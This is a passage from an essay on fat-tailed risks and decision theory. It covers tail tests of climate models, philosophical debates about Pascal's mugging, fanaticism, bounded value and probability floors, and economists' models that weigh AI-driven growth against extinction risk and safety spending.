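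### Testing the climate models

Anthoff and Tol, who had earlier found signs of an infinite expected loss in the FUND climate model, tested for one more directly in *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2021). They ran three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, 100,000 times each with random inputs and calculated the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne. If the tail of the resulting distribution follows a power law, a graph of log probability against log cost is a straight line there, and the slope gives the tail index. They estimated the slope from the largest results, using samples ranging from the top ten to the top 10%. The theorem holds if the index is below 1, because the average cost is then infinite.

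The table gives their maximum-likelihood estimates for η = 1. The columns show the rate of pure time preference, which is the discount applied to future welfare only because it is in the future. The FUND and PAGE figures give extra weight to harm in poor regions.

| Model | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.5 |

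Only FUND's results support the theorem, and only at the lower rates. Without the extra weight for poor regions, its index at 1% is 1.00, which is on the boundary. Anthoff and Tol attribute the difference between DICE and FUND to how the models treat damage. In DICE, damage takes a share of consumption but never all of it, whereas FUND subtracts damage from consumption, so damage can use up all consumption. PAGE also subtracts damage, but its designers set upper and lower limits on its inputs, which partly explains its thin tail.

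FUND's thin tail at a 3% discount rate may be misleading, because discounting by a fixed percentage cannot make an infinite average finite. A higher rate may just move the fat part of the tail too far out for 100,000 runs to show it.

Anthoff and Tol also tested 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. They found a tail index between about 1.0 and 1.3, depending on the method and the weight given to each estimate, and could not reject the hypothesis that the average is infinite. This result is weak evidence about the climate, since the spread of published estimates also reflects economists' disagreements, such as those over discounting. They recommend testing a model in this way before using its results for policy, and they advise against relying on an average that may not exist.

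Policymakers have to decide how much weight to give each possible tail shape even if the evidence cannot settle which is right. Weitzman argued that someone who thinks a fat-tailed model and a critic's thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right should lean towards the fat-tailed advice, because wrongly dismissing a fat tail would do far more harm. He compared this to buying fire insurance when two equally credible experts disagree about whether a house needs it. In the last row of Pindyck's table, weighting the two models equally gives an average of 156, twelve times the thin-tailed value. With the ceiling at 10°C, though, the models agree and averaging them changes almost nothing, so Weitzman's advice also depends on how bad the worst outcome can be.

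### Learning in time to change course

Some critics, including Nordhaus, thought people could wait to learn how severe the danger was and then change course. Learning helps only if people still have time to act on it, and for a catastrophe with no survivors they have to act before it happens.

Late corrections that prevent nine out of ten disasters, regardless of size, leave an infinite expected loss infinite. To make it finite, corrections have to fail less often when the threatened loss is larger. For example, if the chance of a loss above ℓ is 1/ℓ before correction, and a correction fails with probability 1/ℓ when the threatened loss is ℓ, the tail index rises from 1 to 2 and the expected loss becomes finite. Corrections might fail less often for larger losses if worse disasters gave clearer warnings and people tried harder to stop them.

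Weitzman agreed that waiting could be sensible for pollutants such as ozone and sulphur dioxide, which soon leave the air once emissions stop. Carbon dioxide lasts much longer. By the estimates he used, about 70% of any addition remains after 10 years, 35% after a century, 20% after 1,000 years and 5% after 100,000 years. The oceans also store heat, which could eventually release methane from the seabed. He thought relying on a later correction was closer to faith than to science, because he doubted that people would understand these processes well enough to recognise a disaster early, or that they could end all emissions quickly once they did.

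Slow warming also gives people more time. Gerard Roe and the economist Yoram Bauman emphasised this, pointing to the oceans' enormous thermal inertia, in a paper whose abstract appears in Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe*. According to Millner, the time the atmosphere needs to adjust is proportional to the square of the sensitivity, so a planet with a sensitivity of 6°C takes four times as long to settle as one with 3°C.

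But the same slowness makes a high sensitivity hard to detect. In the simple model that Roe suggested to Millner, warming after t years is S[1 − exp(−K√t/S)], where S is the sensitivity and K is a constant. When K√t reaches 1°C, a planet heading for 3°C has warmed by 0.85°C, one heading for 6°C by 0.92°C, and one heading for 10°C by 0.95°C. An observer would have to detect a difference of 0.03°C to tell the last two cases apart. By the time the difference was obvious, much of the carbon dioxide would already be in the air. Weitzman allowed that people might then cool the planet quickly by reflecting sunlight back into space, although he thought that this had fat-tailed problems of its own.

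## 2009 to 2026: philosophers on fanaticism and its alternatives

A finite expected loss can still depend almost entirely on an outcome that will almost certainly never happen, like the asteroid strike in Nordhaus's example, which has a probability of 10^-10. Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to act on such odds, and they often start with a thought experiment about a robbery.

### A mugger without a gun

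Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and so offers Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will come back tomorrow with ten times the money. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance and refuses. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal says he thinks so large a payment is much less likely.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite number of happy days. Pascal values every extra day equally, without limit. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however generous. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, so Pascal expects to gain 100 days in exchange for money that is worth one happy day to him. He can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet. Every number in the deal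 is finite, so doubts about infinity give him no reason to refuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem in a 2007 blog post.

Pascal might have done better to treat happy days as he treated money, by assuming that the chance of the mugger delivering N days falls faster than 1/N. Larger promises would then eventually be worth less in expectation than smaller ones. But it is hard to see why the chance should fall that fast, since someone who can deliver a quadrillion happy days can probably deliver ten quadrillion.

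Some philosophers borrow an old reply to Pascal's wager, that there might be many gods with different demands. For all Pascal knows, some other being will reward him just as well for keeping his wallet, though only the mugger has mentioned a reward. If the two rewards are equally likely and equally large, they cancel, as the expected losses did for Ord and colleagues' dropped pencil. This reply works only if Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing. In Balfour's 2021 sequel, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than to magic.

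### The devil's tickets

Philosophers call people who accept deals like the mugger's fanatics. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, however large, some finite value V is large enough that a probability ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) adds a version for losses. Negative fanaticism is the claim that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some larger finite loss is so bad that accepting the first for certain is better than running that probability of the second. Giving something up to avoid an unlikely harm is often sensible. In Russell's example, Kayla has a slight cough and misses her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and she might have COVID-19.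 It is harder to accept Russell's conclusion, drawn from an earlier estimate of Bostrom's, that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10^24 is better than saving 100,000 lives.

It is also hard to say where reasonable caution ends. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade he offers multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value.

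| Trades made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the person has swapped a certain year of life for an almost certain death that night.

The argument does not depend on the exact numbers. Suppose that a large enough increase in a prize can always more than make up for a slight fall in its probability. A finite number of slight falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero, so a chain of trades, each an improvement on the last, can lead from a sure thing to an extreme long shot. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the long shot is better than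 the sure thing. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to refuse one of the trades or give up transitivity.

Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a trade "timidity". At some point in the chain, a timid person turns down any increase in the prize, even a trillionfold one, because the probability of winning it would fall by a thousandth. A person who gives up transitivity can regard every trade as an improvement and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Larry Temkin has defended this option at length. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept it, but they think their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

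Ordinary caution about risk may not be enough to avoid fanaticism. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, a person adjusts each probability before multiplying it by the value of the prize. If they square the probability, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. But a prize a million times larger makes up for that, so fanaticism still follows if the value of prizes has no limit. A person who keeps transitivity can avoid it only with a limit on value or a rule for disregarding small probabilities.

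### Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks both of these alternatives are worse than fanaticism. He imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would certainly use it to save someone from malaria. The other would research computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future, with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Most people would choose the malaria charity. Wilkinson distrusts this intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These studies are good reasons for caution, but they mostly show that people neglect risks of around 1%, which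 is vastly larger than 10^-24.

Wilkinson then argues that people who reject fanaticism have to make strange comparisons. Suppose that some prize would make a one-in-a-million gamble better than saving one life for certain, but that no prize, however large, would make it better than saving 1,000. Multiplying both the prize and the number of lives saved for certain by 1,000 then makes the gamble no longer better, although its probability and the ratio between the two payoffs have not changed. He finds this absurd if each life is worth as much as the last.

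The alternative is to say that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a certain benefit, however slight. The devil's chain also applies to this view. It implies that for some pair of almost identical probabilities, an enormous prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

Wilkinson considers his last argument the strongest. It uses stochastic dominance, a principle that few decision theorists reject. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

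Suppose an anti-fanatic thinks that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving any number of lives. The total value of the world also includes events that neither option affects, such as what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, and the anti-fanatic may be very unsure how good those were. Let this uncertainty follow a Cauchy distribution with a spread of 1,000 lives, which is a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails. Saving one life then raises the chance that the total passes any given level by at most 0.03 percentage points, because one life is small compared with the spread. With a large enough prize, the gamble raises the chance of passing a level in the middle of the distribution by 0.05 points. The gamble also raises the chance by more at every other level, so it is the better option by stochastic dominance.

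But suppose the anti-fanatic could spend years studying the Indus Valley and find out exactly how good life there was. Whatever the answer, they would no longer be uncertain, so they would go back to thinking that the gamble is no better than saving the life. They should therefore choose the gamble today as the better option, even though they know that learning the answer would make them stop thinking it better.

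### Fanatics change their minds too

Russell found that fanatics have the same problem. If a large enough prize can make up for any fall in probability, one can construct a gamble, like the St Petersburg game, that is better than every one of its own possible outcomes. If two such games, X and Y, are played independently and Y has slightly larger prizes, Y is better before either game. But whatever finite prize Y turns out to pay, someone who learns the result before X is played will wish they had chosen X, because X is better than any finite prize.

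Wilkinson's complaint rests on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever a person learned, it is no better now. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. A fanatic can instead accept a weaker principle that covers only questions with finitely many possible answers. With some further assumptions, it supports fanaticism about gains or losses. Russell sees no good reason to accept the weak principle and reject the strong one, since the same considerations seem to support both. He declines to say whether fanaticism is true.

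Beckstead and Thomas describe a further problem with fanaticism. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize to any guaranteed finite one, so they should also prefer the same chance of an infinite prize. If our descendants had reached the limits of technology and were almost sure that infinite value was impossible, they could use their resources to build a superb but finite utopia. Fanatics would probably instead spend nearly everything on research into infinite value until they were completely certain it would fail.

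### What bounded value costs

Setting a limit on value stops all of this. Economists mostly used a limit in their models to get finite answers, but as a moral view it is a claim about how bad very large losses are.

Suppose the badness of losing N lives is N / (N + 1 billion), which can never exceed 1.

| Lives lost | Badness |
|---|---|
| 12 million | 0.012 |
| 1 billion | 0.5 |
| 8 billion | 0.889 |
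| 80 billion | 0.988 |
| 8 trillion | 0.9999 |

On this scale, the difference between losing 80 billion lives and losing 8 trillion is about 0.012, the same as between losing nobody and losing 12 million. The scale also implies extreme risk-seeking about large losses. An 88% chance of losing 8 trillion lives has an expected badness of 0.88, so it would be better than losing 8 billion for certain. Beckstead and Thomas think this kind of result makes a limit on badness even less plausible than a limit on goodness, since additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

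A larger limit makes these results less extreme but brings back much of the fanaticism the limit was meant to prevent. If the 1 billion in the formula becomes 10^20, losses in the billions count almost in proportion to their size. But a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10^20 lives is then as bad as losing 50 million lives for certain, which many people who object to fanaticism would also find unacceptable.

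The limit also makes choices depend on people whom nobody can affect. The same formula, again with 1 billion, can be applied to the goodness of happy lives. One option creates 1 billion happy lives for certain, and the other has a 60% chance of creating 3 billion. If nobody else ever exists, the certain option scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.45, so the certain option is better. If 10 billion happy people also live in a distant galaxy, whatever anyone here does, the certain option scores 0.917 and the gamble 0.921, so the gamble is better. To make the right choice, one would need to know how many people live in that galaxy. Philosophers had long made a similar complaint about theories that rank populations by average welfare, because those theories can make the value of having a child depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

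Russell shows that people who set no limit on value cannot fully avoid this dependence either. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters, and tosses of a fair coin determine that number. In lottery W, if the first heads comes on toss n, there will be 2^n happy lives. Lotteries X and Y also use a separate bonus coin. The table gives the number of lives when the first heads comes on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on.

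| Lottery | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |
| Two copies of W | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

X has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, which is one life fewer than W at each step. So W is better than X and, for the same reason, better than Y. If distant events never affected which option is better, then W here and another W in a distant galaxy would be better than X here and Y there. But the last two rows are identical. Russell concludes that either what is best here sometimes depends on what is happening far away, or something matters besides the number of lives.

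He also describes a bounded view that avoids the dependence by giving the value in each region of the universe its own limit and adding up the regional values. On this view, once a distant galaxy had nearly reached its limit, no number of extra happy lives there could make up for a large loss here.

Petra Kosonen has shown that if people's welfare adds up, a limit on value can favour a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. For example, one option uses a coin flip to decide which of two people gets 50 good years, and the other person gets none. A second option gives both people 51 good years if the coin lands heads and neither any if it lands tails. The second option is better for each person in expectation, at 25.5 good years instead of 25. But its total is either 102 years or nothing, while the first option guarantees a total of 50. On a scale that reaches half its limit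 at 50 years, the first option scores 0.5 and the second 0.34, so the scale favours the option that is worse for both people.

Someone who accepts these drawbacks may still end up a fanatic, because they can hardly be certain that value has a limit. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and averages over the theories they find possible. If they have even slight confidence in a theory that puts no limit on value, their average has no limit either. This resembles the earlier problem of the analyst who is only 99% sure of a physical limit on damage. Beckstead and Thomas say one could equally take the result as an objection to averaging over moral theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, for example, would instead have people follow the theory they find most credible.

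### What probability floors cost

A floor on probability, such as Buffon's, leaves the value of outcomes alone. Its modern defenders rely on two main arguments.

Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore outcomes with a probability below some small ε. Any reasonable theory lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and because nobody can measure probabilities exactly, a rule that people can follow has to allow some margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, the same reasoning lets them ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. Smith's own version lets ε vary from one decision to another. When a choice has finitely many possible outcomes, ε can be lower than the probability of the least likely one, and then it doesn't prevent fanaticism.

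The usual case for maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. Bradley Monton argues that people live only once, and a human life is too short for extreme long shots to average out. Someone who took a one-in-a-billion gamble every minute for 80 years would have only about a 4% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson finds this somewhat persuasive when people are deciding about their own lives. He finds it less convincing for moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and across all those choices some long shots will eventually succeed. That seems right for independent gambles, but if every gamble depends on the same fact, such as whether the universe permits positronium computers, they will all win or all lose.

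Even with a good reason for a floor, its defenders still face the old question of how to group outcomes. Suppose the floor is one in a million and an accident has a 0.1% chance of killing a thousand people. If an engineer divides the accident into 5,000 equally likely ways it could happen, each has a probability of one in 5 million. Each is below the floor, so a person who ignores them all treats a 1 in 1,000 risk as zero. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about gains. A 50% chance of ten happy years includes a vast number of slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability, and ignoring them all would make the offer worthless.

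Some philosophers repair the rule of ignoring tiny probabilities by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the distribution, except to break ties. If the chance of an accident at least as bad as a given loss is 0.1%, dividing the accident into more specific, less likely versions doesn't change that chance. But the result then depends heavily on where the ends are cut off. With a floor of one in 100,000, creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just under the floor is no better than creating a single good life with a probability just over it. The floor also permits gambles that are nearly as extreme as those it rules out. If the value of lives has no limit, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any sure thing.

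Small risks also add up over time, as they did for Buffon's man of 56. Suppose a society counts any risk below a floor of one in a million as zero. It would then approve a project that has a one in 2 million chance of destroying the society. If it approves 1,000 such projects a year for 1,000 years, its chance of destruction is about 39%. Anyone who assessed the whole programme at the start would have rejected it, yet each approval followed the rule. Yoaav Isaacs objected to Smith in 2016 that neglecting small probabilities can lead people to run enormous risks for very little reward.

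A defender of floors could reply that people should assess the whole programme. That seems sensible, but it removes much of the protection the floor was meant to give. One donation almost certainly makes no difference to whether humanity survives, but a million donations together might. If people have to judge their actions together, the combined probability may be well above the floor. Kosonen reaches a related conclusion about the far future in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. According to a *Summary* of her paper, many people reject the idea that the far future should guide our choices because any one action is so unlikely to affect it. She argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from muggers but does not defeat that idea.

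### Does the future have an expected value?

So far the disagreement has been about whether to act on expected value. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Wilkinson argues that the future may not have an expected value.

Wilkinson starts from the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game with losses as well as gains. If the first heads comes on toss n, the prize is 2^n/n when n is odd, and the player loses that amount when n is even. The expected value is

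1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

In this order, the terms add up to about 0.69. Taking two gains for every loss (1 + ⅓ − ½ + ⅕ + 1/7 − ¼ + …) gives about 1.04, and other orders can give any total. Since nothing about the game favours one order over another, it has no expected value. The gains and the losses each add up to infinity, and one infinity can't be subtracted from the other, so this is a different problem from an infinite average.

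Wilkinson thinks the real future may be similar. Humanity might spread across space in clusters, which the expansion of the universe would carry so far apart that no disaster in one could reach another. Each cluster might die out or found a new one, and founding would be at least as likely as dying out. The more clusters there were, the less likely it would be that all of them died out. The total value of the future would depend on how many clusters there were, how long they lasted, and whether life in them was good or miserable. Wilkinson models this total with a distribution whose tails are so fat that a total 100 times larger is only about ten times less likely to be exceeded. The average is infinite for the good futures and minus infinity for the bad ones, so the future as a whole has no defined expected value.

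The model is speculative, but as with an infinite average, giving it any nonzero probability makes the overall average undefined. Expected value then cannot show that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical consequences are equally good.

One response is to give extreme outcomes less weight. Wilkinson suggests replacing value with its square root, but that is not quite enough for this distribution, because the average remains undefined. A cube root makes the average defined, and on that scale a future 1,000 times better counts only ten times as much. But a cube root has no upper limit, so using it still leads to fanaticism.

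Wilkinson keeps ordinary expected value where it exists and extends it to cases where it does not. His method leaves out an equal share of the probability at each end, say the best 1% and the worst 1%, and averages the rest. He then shrinks the omitted share towards zero and checks whether the average approaches a fixed value. If good and bad futures are exactly symmetrical, that value is zero. To compare two options, he applies the same procedure to the difference between them, and finds that saving the child is better after all. He argues that the equal shares are not arbitrary, because no other proportion gives the right answer for symmetrical distributions. His method violates a standard axiom, because mixing two options with the same third option can change which of them is better.

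The result is an even more extreme fanaticism. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson suspects every faithful extension of expected value will have this consequence. He treats the result as suggestive, because a full account of the possible futures might be too complicated even for his method.

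### How much is one safer century worth?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect an enormous benefit from reducing extinction risk have overestimated the value at stake. He does not object to multiplying probabilities by values.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each brings the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

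v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth 4v, where v is the value of one century. Suppose people could remove this century's risk completely but could not affect later risks. They would be certain to survive this century, which is worth v, and would then face the same future as before, worth 4v. The total would rise from 4v to 5v, a benefit of v. With a 1% risk, the total would rise from 99v to 100v, which is again a benefit of v. When the risk is higher, removing it makes a bigger difference to the chance of survival, but the future being protected is worth less, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

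A benefit of v is still large, since it equals all the value in a century of human life, but it is far smaller than the astronomical numbers that come from adding up all the people who might ever live. The benefit rises only moderately if later centuries are better than earlier ones. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, removing a 20% risk this century is worth 5v.

Whether the danger will pass makes a much larger difference. Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be far safer afterwards. If this century's risk is r and the risk in every later century is s, removing this century's risk is worth v · r/s.

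| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Value of removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1 century |
| 20% | 1% | 20 centuries |
| 20% | 0.1% | 200 centuries |
| 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 centuries |

Thorstad's argument therefore challenges anyone who combines a high estimate of present risk with an astronomical estimate of the benefit of reducing it. They need later risk to be very low and to stay low for a very long time, and they can't show that it will just by pointing out how many people could live in the future. The calculation also assumes that later centuries will be good. Someone who thinks those centuries might contain more misery than happiness should value survival less.

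The model does not settle how to act when people are unsure about the later risk. Someone who is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20%, and gives a 1% chance to its falling to 0.01%, should expect a benefit of about 21 centuries, 20 of which come from the unlikely case. If they thought the later risk might be lower still, that case would account for even more of the expected benefit. So an expected-value maximiser can accept Thorstad's arithmetic, think he is probably right about the risk, and still calculate a very large expected benefit. The same reasoning leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in Pascal's mugging, where a small chance of a huge payoff dominates the expected value.

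## 2024 to 2026: economists put a finite price on extinction by AI

Thorstad measured the benefit of survival in centuries of human life. Weighing extinction against faster economic growth requires a common unit, and economists usually choose consumption. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) made this comparison in consumption terms for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

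### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year there is a probability δ that it kills everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T, for which to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If people start with a consumption of 1, survivors consume c = e^(gT) for ever, and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Jones gives death a value of zero, so expected utility is proportional to

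e^(−δT) · u(e^(gT))

Another year of AI costs δ · u(c), the chance of losing everything times the utility people would lose. It adds g · c · u′(c), the extra consumption times the value of an extra unit. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, in multiples of yearly consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000 per person. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

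How long this takes depends on η. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold for that value to reach 10. With η = 2, the value is 7c − 1, and consumption has to rise only 57%.

| η | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of running AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
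| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run the AI at all, whatever η is. With logarithmic utility, the lower risk figure would justify running it for 40 years. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the model.

The model also assumes that growth stops when the AI does. A blog post that extends it, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, allows for ordinary growth of 2% a year afterwards, which in one case cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. The post also considers a six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% less risky. With 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the pause is worthwhile only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause makes AI 10% less risky.

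### A limit on gains and a limit on losses

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and if it adopts AI, it takes the whole risk of extinction at the start. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With AI, it either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

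| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With η at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because utility has an upper limit. For η = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 for people today and can never exceed 7. AI can therefore add at most 1, while extinction would take away 6, so the highest acceptable risk is one in seven, or 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain, which lowers the figure to 7.1%. With logarithmic utility there is no upper limit, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

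Longer lives are an exception. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the extra years are worth having no matter how rich people already are. With Jones's discounting, this benefit alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction.

The discount rate also has a large effect on the acceptable risk. If AI doesn't lower the death rate and η is above 1, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does, even if AI brings infinite consumption. This form of the collapse comes from the length of the future at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate can raise the acceptable risk. In one of Jones's examples, it is about 91% when the discount rate is close to zero.

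A simpler formula shows how limits on utility affect the answer. Let G be the most that AI can add to today's utility, and L the loss from extinction. An extinction risk p is worth taking if (1 − p) · G is greater than p · L, so the highest acceptable risk is G/(G + L).

| Loss from extinction (L) | Gain of 1 | Gain of 10 | Unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 63% | Anything below 100% |
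| 60 | 1.6% | 14% | Anything below 100% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | No answer |

"Bounded utility" can therefore mean a limit on gains, which makes the best policy stricter, or a limit on losses, which makes it looser. The standard utility function with η above 1 limits only gains, so Jones limits the loss separately by giving death a value of zero, much as Weitzman did with λ. For a compute cap, the limit on gains applies to the forgone benefit K, and the limit on losses applies to L.

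η is not obviously above 1. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari cites estimates that the value people place on life rises by 0.5% to 1% when their income rises by 1%. In Jones's framework this percentage equals η + 1/6, which puts η between about 0.3 and 0.8. If η were 2, the value of life would rise by 2.2%.

In Jones's first model, with η = 0.5, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it is never optimal to stop using AI. Each extra year raises expected utility, even though the chance of survival falls towards zero.

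### What to spend on making AI safer

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took the development of AI for granted and asked how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Paying that sum over 10 to 20 years would take roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

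Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount. He had earlier estimated, with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, that people would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a virus with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

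Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, up to half of which people could remove by spending. Each full year's GDP spent halves what remains of the removable part. People count only their own remaining lives, each worth 180 years of consumption today. Under these assumptions, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If they also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the figure is 29.5%.

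Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random ones. In the main set of runs, the risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that can be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million.

| Set of runs | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs in which spending nothing is best | Runs in which at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
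| Main set | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| Counting one future generation | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or when spending hardly reduces it. In the 1% case, spending nothing would become best if the risk were 0.1% instead, or if people could remove only a tenth of the 1% risk.

These results are hard to reconcile with a $10 million value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person but lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to count all ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year as the cost. If the cost also covers ten years, the same equations imply that the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero, and that spending 15.8% a year is best only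 if the risk is 10%. The simpler $100,000 calculation avoids this problem, but it gives the most that people would pay to eliminate a 1% risk.

The world may still be spending too little on AI safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a forum post about Jones's paper, cites an estimate that global spending on AI safety in 2024 was just over $100 million, or about 0.0003% of American GDP. The first few billion dollars could easily do more good per dollar than Jones assumes in his formula.

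*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* includes the objection that some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, far less than $10 million. This is a good reason for a donor to compare the two causes, but $5,000 is the cost of saving a life, not the amount people would pay to avoid their own deaths.

### Does the value of a life carry over to extinction?

Jones's calculation treats extinction as 8 billion separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but doubts that people value avoiding extinction in this way. She puts US spending on asteroid defence at a generous $3 billion, and guesses that it has halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid devastates the country. Over ten years, that saves an expected 4,000 or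 so of its 340 million people, at about $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for the same horizon is $7.5 million per life.

Chevalier's estimate is rough. About 40% of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, but her calculation treats them as killing everyone in the country. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's figure. It is also unclear whether the budget reflects what people want, as with Nordhaus's earlier argument about asteroid budgets. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge.

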